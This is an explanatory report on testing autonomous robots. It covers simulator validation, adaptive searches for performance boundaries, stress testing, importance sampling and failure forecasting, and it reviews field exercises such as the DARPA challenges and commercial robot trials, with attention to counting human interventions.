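Testers can make validation more demanding by writing down the simulator's predictions before the physical trials, choosing some trial conditions at random, and including conditions more severe than any used to tune the simulator. They should report the error for each condition, because one overall correlation can hide a large error in the condition that matters most. If the predictions hold in light and moderate smoke, testers have some reason to trust them in slightly thicker smoke.

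That reasoning works only while the same physical effects apply. Thick smoke may also heat the sensors or leave soot on the lenses, and if a simulator left out heat and soot, nothing in its results would reveal the omission. A simulator that reproduced all of Ingenuity's flights over pebbles could still have predicted safe landings among the sand ripples if its builders had given the sand slightly too much texture.

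## Can testers find the point where performance collapses?

Testers can find a collapse in performance with far fewer runs if they use each result to choose which conditions to test next. When they choose conditions at fixed intervals or at random, most runs test conditions where the outcome is hardly in doubt. They are looking for a performance boundary, which is a region of the test space (all combinations of the conditions they vary) where a small change in conditions causes a large change in outcome.

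In one example from Mullins and colleagues, a simulated underwater vehicle had to pass a five-sided obstacle on its way to a waypoint. With the obstacle in one position, the vehicle hit it. When they moved the obstacle by 0.01 in the simulation's units, the vehicle had enough room to avoid it. The vehicle then estimated that the remaining route was too long for its fuel and headed for its recovery point. Coarsely spaced tests could easily have missed this difference.

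### Searching along one factor

Suppose testers want to know how much smoke a mapping robot can tolerate. They measure smoke density on a scale from 0 to 100 and run 20 trials at each density they choose. They don't know that the robot succeeds about 95% of the time up to a density of 66, or that its success rate then drops steeply and stays near 10% from 70 upwards.

Testing every 5 units takes 21 densities and 420 trials, and places the drop between 65 and 70. The testers could instead test the two ends of the scale first, then keep testing the middle of the interval that must contain the drop. The table shows how this might go.

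| Density tested | Successes in 20 trials | Interval that contains the drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 100 | 19 and 2 | 0 to 100 |
| 50 | 19 | 50 to 100 |
| 75 | 2 | 50 to 75 |
| 62.5 | 18 | 62.5 to 75 |
| 68.75 | 7 | 62.5 to 68.75 |
| 65.6 | 19 | 65.6 to 68.75 |

After 140 trials the interval is about 3 units wide. An even grid would need 33 densities and 660 trials to do as well.

The halving search needs fewer runs because it assumes that success drops only once. Suppose the robot uses its camera up to a density of 30 and radar above that, and it performs badly between 20 and 30 because the camera already works poorly there. The halving search never tests anything between 0 and 50, so it misses this drop, while the even grid catches it. A good search therefore has to include some runs at densities where the results so far suggest no problem.

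Halving also returns a density for a robot that never collapses. If success declined evenly from 95% to 10% across the whole scale, the search would settle near 53, where the robot succeeds half the time, even though performance doesn't drop sharply there. To distinguish the two robots, testers also need the densities at which success falls to, say, 80% and 20%. These are about 3 units apart for the robot that collapses and 71 for the one that declines evenly.

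### Searching many factors at once

With two factors, the boundary is usually a line instead of a point, and with three it is a surface, so halving an interval no longer works. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool for this harder problem and installed it at a US Navy test centre in Keyport, Washington.

A test engineer first defines the test space, such as the positions of obstacles and the strength of the current, and then a tree of scores. The top level has two scores, mission success and safety success. Mission success branches into items such as reaching each waypoint, and safety success into items such as avoiding each obstacle. The bottom level consists of continuous measurements, such as the vehicle's closest distance to an obstacle, which are converted into passes and failures using thresholds. Using more measurements can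 reveal more kinds of boundary, but the test then searches for each one less thoroughly.

The tool then simulates some scenarios and fits a surrogate model, a statistical model that predicts the scores of untested scenarios from the tested ones. The surrogate runs much faster than the simulation, in which a single mission can take hours. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version that chose each new scenario by combining predictions of how steeply the score changes there and how uncertain the model is. The best-performing later version looks for scenarios where the predicted variance is high and earlier samples are far away. High variance directs the search towards suspected boundaries, while the preference for distant points also sends it into unexplored regions, a safeguard that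 the halving search lacked. The tool simulates the new scenario, updates the model and repeats the process until it reaches its limit on runs.

Finally, the tool groups scenarios with similar outcomes and looks for pairs of almost identical scenarios that belong to different groups. Each pair straddles a boundary where the outcome changes sharply, and the small difference between the two scenarios is a clue to the cause.

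Mullins and colleagues tested the early version of the search on artificial mathematical surfaces whose boundaries they knew. On a surface with sharp edges, it covered nearly the whole boundary with less than half as many samples as a Latin hypercube, a standard design that spreads samples evenly over the range of each factor. However, the search still needed many more samples for three factors than for two.

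The final grouping step can also make mistakes. The researchers tested two grouping methods on 5,000 evenly spread samples from a surface with a mixture of cliffs, slopes and noise. One method found 86% of the samples near a boundary, but only half of the samples it flagged were near one. The other found only 58% of the samples near a boundary, but 76% of those it flagged were correct. An engineer can't assume that a list of boundary pairs is complete.

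### When chance blurs the boundary

Mullins and colleagues used the 40,000 scenarios mentioned earlier to study how randomness affects a boundary. As they moved the forbidden zone, the vehicle's closest distance to it followed a curve with random scatter. The boundary was therefore a band of zone positions over which the chance of a safety violation rose gradually.

The researchers then built artificial systems with the same kind of noise, so that they would know where the true boundaries were and could vary the width of the bands. They compared the tool's adaptive search with a Sobol design, another way to spread samples evenly, by measuring how many samples fell close to a true boundary and how much of the boundary the samples covered. The adaptive search did better when the band was narrow, but its advantage shrank as the band widened and disappeared once the band's standard deviation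 reached 0.35 (the study tried values from 0 to 0.4). By then outcomes were mixed everywhere, and earlier results gave the search no useful guidance. This comparison did not use the underwater simulator, so testers cannot apply 0.35 as a threshold for other robots.

Continuous measurements can help when pass/fail results become too noisy. In the underwater simulation, the researchers increased the drift in the vehicle's navigation from zero to 0.3 and then 1 metre per second. The boundaries based on mission and safety success spread until they filled the test space. Those based on the distances to the waypoint and the recovery point did not move, even when the vehicle consistently missed its target. The vehicle still made the same decisions in the same places despite its unreliable navigation, so engineers who looked only at success and failure might have tried to repair the wrong part of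 the software.

Mullins and colleagues consider a sharp boundary desirable, partly because it helps engineers isolate the cause of a change. A sharp boundary can be compatible with graceful degradation, depending on the outcomes on either side. A vehicle that switches abruptly from completing its mission to returning home has a sharp boundary but stays safe. A sharp boundary between completing the mission and colliding is dangerous. A blurred boundary doesn't guarantee graceful degradation either, because the average success rate may fall gradually while each mission still ends in either full success or a crash. Testers therefore need to record which outcomes a boundary separates as well as where it lies.

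### Searching for likely sequences of disturbances

The scenarios so far have fixed settings, such as the position of an obstacle. Many failures instead come from a series of events, such as a gust followed by a missed sensor reading. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely series that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, explain that asking only whether a failure is possible is often pointless. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into one's lane too late for any driver to avoid a crash.

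Let xₜ be the disturbance at time t, such as the strength of a gust, and let sₜ be the state of the simulation. The search looks for the disturbances that maximise

∏ p(xₜ | sₜ),

the product of their probabilities, on condition that the run ends in failure. Suppose a robot on a ledge falls after either one gust of four standard deviations or three gusts in a row of two standard deviations each. If gusts follow a bell curve and the air is otherwise still, the three moderate gusts are about seven times as likely as the single violent one. Engineers who tested only ever stronger single gusts would miss the more probable way to fall.

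The search uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to make choices that earn a higher reward. At each step the program picks a disturbance and receives the logarithm of that disturbance's probability as a reward, so unlikely disturbances earn less. If the run ends in failure, the program gets a bonus. Otherwise it gets a penalty equal to the miss distance, for example how far the robot stayed from the edge. The penalty guides the program towards failure before it has found any. The bonus is the same for every failure, so the search treats a scrape and a fatal crash alike unless the testers define failure more narrowly.

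Lee and colleagues' version treats the simulator as a black box, so it only needs to set the random seed and read back the probability of each step, the miss distance and whether a failure occurred. They used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to warn pilots of possible collisions. They searched for the most likely near-collisions between two or three aircraft, and the developers received the results. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to driverless cars, where deep reinforcement learning found more likely failures than the earlier tree search and found them more efficiently.

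Directed search can find far more failures than random testing. *Stress Testing Autonomous Racing Overtake Maneuvers with RRT* used rapidly-exploring random trees (RRT) to search for crashes in software for racing cars. The search found several times more crashes overall than random sampling, and for some of the software it found tens to hundreds of times more in the second half of the track. These counts measure how well the search finds crashes, not how often the cars would crash in a normal race.

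"Most likely" also means most likely under the testers' model of disturbances. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different times are independent. Once smoke reaches a camera, it will almost certainly spoil ten pictures in a row. But if each picture has a 1% chance of being unusable, and the chances are independent, the probability of ten in a row is one in 10²⁰, and the search would treat it as practically impossible. The testers have to build the dependence between disturbances into the simulation, perhaps by making the arrival of smoke a single disturbance with lasting effects.

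A search that finds no failure also doesn't prove that none exists. Formal verification, which exhaustively checks a mathematical model or proves properties of it, can rule out failures within the model, but Lee and colleagues note that it is difficult to apply to large and complex systems. Engineers often have to simplify the model or check only part of the system.

### Estimating how often rare failures happen

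The single most likely failure may account for only a small part of the total risk. To estimate the total, testers can use importance sampling, which makes dangerous conditions more common in the test than they are in reality and then corrects for this. If p(x) is the real probability of condition x, and q(x) is the probability with which testers draw it, the estimated failure probability from n runs is

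(1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/q is the weight of the run. If the test makes a condition 100 times more common than it really is, each failure in that condition counts as one hundredth of a failure.

Suppose the sideways push of the wind on a robot follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and the robot falls if the push to the right exceeds 4. The probability of a fall is about 3.2 in 100,000. If testers draw pushes from the same bell curve but centre it on 4, about half their runs end in a fall. After weighting the results to correct for the shift, 1,000 runs give an estimate with a standard error of about 7% of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need about seven million runs to match that precision.

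The estimate becomes unstable if the test rarely draws conditions that cause a substantial share of the real failures. Suppose the robot is weaker on its other side and also falls if the push to the left exceeds 3. The true probability of a fall is then about 1.4 in 1,000. Testers who centre their draws on a push of 4 to the right will almost never draw a strong push to the left, so their estimate stays near 3.2 in 100,000, more than 40 times too low. The runs still give similar results, and the calculated standard error is reassuringly small. If a push of 3 to the left were drawn, its weight would be about 485 million, and this one run would raise the estimated probability far above 1.

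Long runs are also a problem because a run's weight is the product of the ratios for all its disturbances. If each of 100 disturbances is 1.1 times as likely in reality as in the test, the weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. A few runs can then determine the whole estimate. Testers can detect this by checking whether a few weights dominate the total, but that check would not have revealed the missing pushes to the left.

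One safeguard is to draw some conditions from their real distribution. If a tenth of the draws come from that distribution, no weight can exceed 10. In the wind example, though, 100 such draws would have only about a 13% chance of including a push of more than 3 to the left. Another safeguard is to search for failures first, then design the sampling around every kind found. Adaptive stress testing would probably have found the push to the left, because that is the more likely way to fall.

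All of this requires p(x), the real probability of each condition. Testers can estimate it from weather records for ordinary wind, but they have to assume it for conditions nobody has met.

### Forecasting failures from edited pictures

Building a simulator that looks realistic enough for a camera-based policy can take months. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast failures without one. Red teaming means looking for a system's weaknesses as an opponent would. Their method takes pictures from the start of ordinary trials and uses an image generator to edit them to show a specified change, such as a person beside the table. The generator makes four versions of each edit, and a vision-language model picks the best or rejects them all.

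The method then measures how unfamiliar each edited picture is to the policy. A learned policy converts a picture into a long list of numbers before it chooses an action. The method compares this list with the lists for ordinary training pictures, and if even the closest ones are too different, it labels the edited picture an anomaly. The forecast is simply

predicted success rate = 1 − share of anomalies.

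The researchers set the threshold so that the formula matches the actual success rate under normal conditions. Their two policies picked up objects in about 65% of normal trials, so the threshold had to classify about 35% of ordinary pictures as anomalies. If 90% of the pictures with a particular change are anomalies, the predicted success rate is 10%.

To check the forecasts, Majumdar and colleagues ran more than 500 trials on a real robot arm under twelve changes to its surroundings. They changed the colour of the lighting or the table, added objects such as a laptop or a bin, had a person stand close by, and altered the height of the table. A new table height reduced one policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while the person made little difference. The method correctly predicted which of the two would do more harm, though this was not obvious in advance.

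Across the twelve changes, the forecasts differed from the measured success rates by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Some of this difference is measurement noise, because each measured rate came from little more than 20 trials. Even a perfect forecast would have missed by an average of up to about 9 points. The first policy's error is therefore close to the smallest this experiment could have shown, while the second's is about twice as large. Majumdar and colleagues describe both errors as roughly within the range of noise, which seems generous for the second. Forecasts that can easily be 20 points off are accurate enough for choosing what to test next, but not for deciding whether to let the robot work near people.

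The researchers also ran the anomaly detector on real pictures of the changed scenes, and the average errors were 20 and 21 points. These forecasts were noisier because they used only about 20 real pictures per change instead of 100 edited ones. Still, the result suggests that unrealistic editing isn't the main problem. A policy can succeed even when a picture looks unfamiliar to it, or fail just after one that looks familiar. The method also can't detect changes that the camera doesn't show, such as an object that is heavier but looks the same.

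Its forecasts were useful for training. Majumdar and colleagues collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where it forecast the worst performance, and retrained one policy with them. The policy's success rate in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold, though a rate can rise sevenfold only if it starts at 14% or less. The policy also succeeded more often under lighting colours and table colours that the new demonstrations did not include.

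### Forecasting whole attempts

Later work simulates the whole attempt instead of judging its first image, so it can reveal a robot that starts well and goes wrong halfway. Google DeepMind took this approach in tests with the Veo video model, and some of the same researchers took part. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) combines a faster video model with a vision-language model that scores the robot's progress, so no person has to watch the videos. It reports a correlation of 0.989 with real evaluations across tasks and environments.

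Like other simulators, a video model can rank policies well without predicting their success rates accurately, as the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) also concludes. More important for graceful degradation, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* that their video model tended to underestimate a policy's performance when its actions resembled the training data and to overestimate it when they didn't.

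If robots in unfamiliar conditions also tend to make unfamiliar movements, such a model would understate how sharply their performance declines. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of attempts in clear air and 10% in thick smoke, and the model predicts 75% and 30%. The model ranks the two conditions correctly but predicts a drop of 45 points instead of 80. Quevedo and colleagues did not test degradation curves, so this effect is not established, but testers should check for it.

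### What a search leaves out

A search covers only the parameters that someone chose to vary. Predictive red teaming has the same limit, because people name the changes in advance. Majumdar and colleagues suggest repeating the process with new changes similar to the ones predicted to hurt performance most. This would widen the search around known weaknesses, but testers who started with changes in lighting probably wouldn't find a problem caused by a worn joint.

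Searches also tend to exploit errors in the simulator. Suppose a robot really fails in one scenario out of 1,000, and the simulator wrongly shows a failure in another two. In a random sample, this raises the estimated failure rate by only 0.2 percentage points. But a search that finds real and false failures equally easily will produce a list in which two out of three entries are false. If the simulator's errors make false failures easier to find than real ones, that share will be higher. The Department of Defense therefore lists sufficiently representative models and simulations as a requirement for boundary testing.

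Testers can use physical trials to identify failures that occur only in the simulator. Real failures that the simulator doesn't reproduce are more dangerous, because even a better search algorithm would not find them.

Each search also applies to only one version of the software. An update that keeps the underwater vehicle farther from obstacles might prevent the collision in the example but leave too little fuel for a different mission. The Department of Defense recommends repeating known failure tests after every code change. This catches old faults that return, but the new version's boundary may lie in conditions the old tests don't cover.

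Lee and colleagues offer a more direct check, called differential adaptive stress testing. It runs the old and new versions side by side and searches for likely disturbances that make only the new one fail. They used it to compare ACAS X with the collision-warning system it was meant to replace. The method works well for finding what an update has made worse, but it misses failures that both versions share, so testers still need an ordinary search.

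### Choosing field tests

Defenders of boundary search can accept most of these limits, because they don't have to treat its results as proof of safety. Mullins and colleagues designed their tool to make field tests more cost-effective. They argue that it makes little sense to spend an expensive day at sea on scenarios where everyone already knows what the vehicle will do. The Department of Defense also recommends using boundary testing to choose areas for real-world tests.

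This is a strong argument when physical trials are scarce. Suppose a simulation places the smoke robot's collapse between densities of 65 and 69, and the testers can run only 12 real trials. If they spread the trials evenly from 0 to 100, only one or two will fall near the predicted drop. If they instead run six at a density of 55 and six at 80, they can check whether the robot really works below the drop and fails above it. If the robot fails all six trials at 55, the testers have found a serious error in the simulator. They would need to start at 55, where the simulation predicts success, and make sure that a failure can't hurt anyone.

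The gap between 55 and 80 is deliberate. Testers can place a simulated obstacle to within a hundredth of a unit, but they can't control real smoke or ocean currents that finely. Two physical trials meant to fall on opposite sides of a narrow boundary could easily end up on the same side.

Testers also shouldn't average the results of boundary trials into a success rate. They chose those conditions for their difficulty, so six failures in twelve trials don't mean that the robot would fail half the time in ordinary use. They should reserve some trials for randomly chosen conditions, even if that makes the boundary estimate less exact, because boundary trials alone are unlikely to expose a weakness that the search missed.

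## What do field exercises add, and what do they miss?

In a field exercise, testers send the whole robot, with its operators and radio link, into a place they only partly control. Faults can then combine in ways nobody planned, and factors nobody listed can turn up. But each run is expensive, so there are few, and so many conditions change together that the cause of a failure is often unclear.

The Department of Defense recommends a final evaluation called operational and mission-based testing. The robot carries out a realistic mission alongside crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and testers confront it with several threats at once because threats can interact. The Department expects this to verify that the robot is ready for its mission, but warns that such exercises take a lot of time and money and that some hostile conditions are hard to reproduce. A team can repeat such an exercise only a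 few times, so "verify" seems too strong.

Field exercises are better than laboratory tests at revealing factors that engineers have overlooked. Engineers at Dusty Robotics, which makes a robot that prints building plans on the floors of construction sites, scattered debris from real sites across their office and wore hard hats and gloves while testing the robot there. Then, at an early job in San Francisco, the robot's Wi-Fi became unusably slow because of the private networks in a 30-storey residential building next door. In *What robot makers learn from the people using their machines*, an article in The Infinite Loop by Nebius sponsored by a technology company, co-founder Philipp Herget says Dusty "would have never expected" this. Once engineers know about such interference, they can recreate it in the laboratory with a roomful of routers and measure how performance falls as it increases.

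### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, held the finals of its Robotics Challenge in June 2015. Each robot had an hour to drive a car, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, cross rubble, climb stairs and do a surprise task, such as moving a plug from one socket to another. According to *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), a person could have finished in under five minutes.

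At the DARPA Robotics Challenge, DARPA deliberately degraded the radio link. Operators always had a 9,600-baud connection, but a fast one only periodically. A 100-kilobyte picture would have taken well over a minute to arrive over the slow link. The robots also carried their own power and had no safety line. Robohub's *Don’t be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA Robotics Challenge* explains that almost every team used a crane or tether in ordinary testing, because these heavy machines often broke when they fell.

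*Why So Many Robots Struggled with the DARPA Challenge* (Crowe, 2015) reports that only three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks. Ten scored more than half the points. Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* reports that only three of 16 teams did so at the 2013 trials, which were easier and had constant communications.

For *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues asked the teams to explain their own failures. Each of the top six teams reported at least one major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. The researchers found no evidence that any robot fell because it moved too fast, and the time pressure seems to have affected the people instead.

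Small differences from the practice course also caused failures. KAIST, the winning team, had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Another team's robot misjudged the height of the ground by four centimetres and fell as it left the rough terrain. Three teams had software bugs that caused falls or other trouble, although they had tested extensively in simulation and on replicas of the course. A team can therefore rehearse the right tasks on the right robot and still miss a fault. Atkeson and colleagues doubt that more simulation would have helped much.

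One failure shows how problems can build on each other. The robot from Germany's Team NimbRo got caught on a piece of debris. Its operators had never practised for this situation, so they spent a long time trying to free it. Meanwhile its motors overheated, which made it even harder to free. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018) recommends more sensors at the front of the robot and training operators to get it unstuck. Separate tests of debris handling, operator skill and motor temperature could easily have missed this sequence.

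The most informative radio failures were accidental. On the second day, Atkeson's team, WPI-CMU, lost contact with its robot for at least six minutes in an area where DARPA had promised full communications. The robot stood in front of the stairs. A rival robot, CHIMP, apparently lost contact while driving and crashed the car, though Atkeson and colleagues think it could easily have stopped by itself. These accidents showed that the teams had prepared for the slow link they expected, but neither had programmed a response to losing the link entirely.

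Every robot combined some autonomy with some remote control. Operators usually pointed out objects such as valves, while the robots planned their steps and kept their balance. People had to physically rescue many robots, and no two-legged robot that fell got up again. Atkeson and colleagues judge that, among the teams that attempted every task, only CHIMP and WPI-CMU would have survived both days without physical rescue.

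This judgement deserves some caution, because Atkeson, Babu and colleagues belonged to the WPI-CMU team and wrote *NO FALLS, NO RESETS* partly to settle a dispute with the CHIMP team. They also admit to their own bugs and failed preparations, which makes the account more credible. They attribute their steady results to software that stopped the robot when it detected a possible catastrophe, so that an operator could step in. But two runs without a fall show with 95% confidence only that the chance of a fall per run is below about 78%.

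### The Subterranean Challenge

Teams in the DARPA Robotics Challenge knew the type of valve, the door handle and the car in advance, and most did not prepare for wide variations. DARPA kept the course secret for the final of its Subterranean Challenge in September 2021. The course had tunnels, caves and urban passages built inside a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky. DARPA lists large drops, falling debris, mud, sand and water among the obstacles across the whole challenge, and the final also had dense smoke.

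Teams had an hour to locate 40 objects, including backpacks, fire extinguishers and heated mannequins. Only one person per team could communicate with the robots during a run. This rule was meant to minimize human intervention, according to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022).

CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61 each found 23 of the 40 objects in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge final, according to Robohub's *Team CERBERUS wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*. CERBERUS won because it reported its last object a minute earlier. The other teams scored 18, 17, 13, 7, 2 and 2, according to Robotics 24/7's *Team CERBERUS and Team Dynamo Win DARPA Subterranean Challenge Final Event*.

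About halfway through the winning run, one of the CERBERUS robots walked into a false wall. The wall hung loose, so it gave a little and swung back. The robot kept backing away and hitting it again for a few minutes, according to Popular Science's *These robots are DARPA’s hope for the future of cave warfare*. It did not detect that it was making no progress, but CERBERUS had four such walking robots, so the team could keep searching while one was stuck.

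CoSTAR, the team with 13 points, took eight robots to the event but deployed them normally in only one run. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) attributes this to poor hardware integration, after pandemic restrictions kept the team out of its laboratory, and to unexpected device failures in the robots' built-in walking systems during the final round. It stresses that the failures were not in the team's own autonomy equipment. That distinction matters to a researcher judging the software, but much less to a rescue service, which needs the whole machine to work.

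*Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) describes in unusual detail the human help that MARBLE, the third-place team, received. The team's supervisor intervened manually five times, and seven of its 18 objects came from first-person video. The radio link was also better than the team had expected, and the team took advantage of it. MARBLE's score is therefore weak evidence of how it would have done with the poor link it had prepared for.

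### Robots working with medics

Unlike the earlier competitions, the final of the DARPA Triage Challenge, in November 2026, compared medics using robots with medics working without them. Drones and ground robots helped medics find casualties and decide whom to treat first. The scenarios included the aftermath of a tornado in daylight and an attack on a military base at night. UA.News' *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA*, citing Ars Technica, reports that the winning team, RoboScout from the University of Maryland, and its medics found every casualty, while medics without robots found about half.

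That is a large difference, and finding casualties quickly is what the robots are for. But RoboScout's operators controlled its robots manually for almost 40% of each run, so the comparison is between medics alone and medics with robots and remote operators. It also doesn't show how the robots would have done if the operators had lost contact. DARPA's *Systems competition* lists five measures in the final score. Half the score depends on how quickly and accurately the machines locate and assess casualties, but no measure covers how often a person took the controls.

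In *UMD's Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage…* (Herschbach, 2026), the team's leader, Derek Paley, credits a "culture of experimentation and field testing". *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous* (Tucker, 2026) describes one rehearsal with a 13-vehicle pile-up and two dozen victims played by actors and talking mannequins. Actors can scream and bleed convincingly, but their hearts and lungs are healthy. DARPA's programme manager, Jeremy Pamplin, said that the teams had trained their models mostly in simulated conditions, so they still need to check them against data from real trauma patients.

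### A shopping unit, a shop and an army test

Recent trials outside these competitions have used realistic settings, but their organisers have published much less. In 2026, Dstl, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, described a trial of robots that clean up chemical, biological and radiological contamination. Drones, a robot dog and wheeled vehicles had to find their way through an empty shopping unit and detect, sample and clean up contamination. Dstl lists poor light, obstacles and hard-to-reach surfaces as difficulties, and says that indoor air currents and walls of the same colour can cause trouble for drones.

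These are useful additions to a list of test factors. However, Dstl published no success rates or failure counts, and it says operators could switch the autonomous vehicles to remote control but not how often they did. The announcement shows only what the robots attempted, so it can't support a claim about graceful degradation. Testing in an empty unit also leaves out frightened shoppers, who might block an aisle or run towards a robot.

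The Chinese robot maker AGIBOT tested six of its wheeled humanoids among real customers in a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours on 2 and 3 November 2026, and streamed the test live. The robots performed 1,730 tasks, including 683 greetings and 147 coffee orders, according to Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robots Put On 24-Hour Shift At China Convenience Store*. Four of the six passed the company's assessment. The cleaning robot came across a full rubbish bin on its route, strayed out of the shop and could not find its way back. The shelf-stocking robot didn't reliably notice and replace missing products.

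The total of 1,730 is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Almost 40% of the tasks were greetings, which are difficult to fail badly. Another 405 were table cleaning and shelf work, presumably by the two robots that did not pass. The bin incident is more informative because an ordinary object in the wrong place led to a failure that was neither a gradual decline nor a safe stop. A robot that leaves a shop on a busy road could cause an accident.

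VietTimes' *1.730 nhiệm vụ trong 24 giờ* reports that AGIBOT also set some of the surprises. Assessors blocked an aisle with a person and a box, and mixed up the chewing gum on a shelf. A company that chooses its own surprises can avoid those it expects its robots to fail, though two of the six robots failed in public anyway.

At a US Army humanoid competition, a robot called Alex followed voice commands across a field, then walked through woods and over gravel under remote control. It tried and failed to pour soil into a bucket, and finally collapsed and was carried off on a stretcher, according to Military Times' *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* (2026). Its maker, IHMC Robotics, was one of the five winners. A few months earlier, *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* had reported that Alex could pass through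 doors and sort objects automatically, with little operator attention. The two accounts don't conflict because the tasks were different, but a buyer could not have learned from the earlier results or the prize how Alex copes with rough ground.

### Counting human help

A good operator can hide a robot's decline unless testers count interventions. At an earlier Subterranean Challenge event, a software bug kept ordering a CERBERUS robot to return home. From about the 38th minute, the supervisor had to steer it more and more often. After 54 minutes he gave up on autonomous exploration and chose every waypoint himself, according to *CERBERUS* (2022). The robot continued to explore, and the run produced three correct finds. Plotting interventions over time would have revealed the failing autonomy long before the score did.

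Even a complete count doesn't show how well the robot would have done alone. Suppose a robot completes 12 of 20 missions alone and six with help, and fails the other two. Together, the robot and its operator succeeded in 90% of missions. If the robot needed help every time it got it, it would have succeeded in only 60% alone. If it never needed the help, it would have succeeded in 90% alone. If operator errors also caused both failures, as often happened at the Robotics Challenge, it might have completed all 20.

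*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) compared human-robot teams with full autonomy over 16 search missions adapted from the Subterranean Challenge. Operators said they sometimes let the robots attempt a difficult situation before stepping in. A patient operator will therefore record fewer interventions than a nervous one, even with the same robot. Testers can reduce this variation by running some missions in which operators may intervene only to prevent harm.

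The type of help also matters. MARBLE reported five interventions and RoboScout reported almost 40% manual control, but these figures aren't comparable because one counts events and the other measures time. A useful log would record when each intervention began and ended, who or what prompted it, and whether the operator set a new goal, corrected a movement or had to pick the robot up.

*Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019) shows that field exercises can record failures in detail. In 33 timed runs on tasks related to bomb disposal, the humanoid succeeded 19 times, fell 10 times and got stuck in a position it couldn't walk out of four times. The researchers traced the causes of the failures and timed the robot's movements separately from its pauses for the operator. In one case it spent more than 13 minutes waiting for commands. The total time alone would not show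 whether the robot or its operator was slow.

How much human help is acceptable depends on the job. Luis Rayas, chief technology officer of Chef Robotics, told The Infinite Loop by Nebius that his food-packing robots would lose almost all their advantage if people had to intervene even 5% of the time. A search team might accept far more intervention, provided the radio link holds.

### Why field results are hard to read

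With only one or two runs, a ranking may depend heavily on the scenario or on luck. In DARPA's published scores for the 2025 Triage Challenge event, the overall winner had 536 points in one run but only 192 in the other, where it came fourth. Another team came sixth in the run where the winner scored 536 and second in the other. Since each team attempted each scenario once, nobody can tell whether these changes reflect real strengths and weaknesses or chance.

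Conditions also tend to change together. DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* describes courses in that 2025 event with degraded sensing, moving obstacles, darkness and rough ground. At the Robotics Challenge, both the quality of communications and the tasks varied across the course, so a slow performance at the valve can't be attributed to poor communications without further tests.

Safety measures can remove the worst conditions from an exercise and alter the ones that remain. Organisers can't expose the public to a real chemical spill, and they would stop a robot before it hit someone. During the Valkyrie trials, the hoist that protected the robot from falls dragged on it and contributed to some of the times it got stuck. Conversely, when DARPA banned safety lines at the Robotics Challenge rehearsal, WPI-CMU and IHMC skipped most tasks because they feared a fall would wreck their robots.

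Selective publication makes the record even harder to interpret. Atkeson and colleagues complain that videos of falling robots drew far more attention than explanations of the falls. They also say that roboticists had made many convincing videos of their robots, but that most robots did poorly once someone else controlled the test. Both kinds of video give a biased sample. In a blog post, *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, the consultant Neely (2026) sensibly suggests asking a vendor how often its robot stops, what it does then and who notices.

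### How to learn more from each exercise

The exercises differ in how fully they used five practices that would make their results more informative. In the table, "not reported" means the published accounts described here give no information on that practice.

| Exercise | Undisclosed conditions | Planned changes in severity | Logged interventions | Independent scoring | Continued until failure |
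|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics Challenge | Surprise task | Radio link varied | Voluntary self-reports | Yes | No, one hour |
| Subterranean Challenge | Whole course | Sectors rated for difficulty | Some teams | Yes | No, one hour |
| Triage Challenge | Not reported | Harder in the second year | Manual share for the winner | Yes | No, fixed time |
| Dstl trial | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Dstl assessed partners' robots, no scores | Not reported |
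| AGIBOT trial | A few, chosen by the company | Busy and quiet periods | Not reported | No | No, 24 hours |

The Subterranean Challenge did the most to keep its conditions secret, though teams still knew what kinds of object to look for and had already competed in tunnels and urban spaces. Organisers could go further by letting an outsider add one obstacle that even the course designers don't know about until the day of the event.

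Varying the severity of conditions deliberately would help organisers separate the causes of poor performance. DARPA rated the difficulty of every sector of the underground course, but a rating that combines terrain, smoke and radio trouble can't show which of them matters. Organisers could instead send each robot down the same corridor four times, in clear air and in smoke, each with a good and a bad radio link, to see whether smoke does more harm when the link is bad. They would need to vary the order because operators learn the route, and four runs would still give only a rough indication. If simulation has already suggested where performance collapses, they can choose smoke levels on either side of that point.

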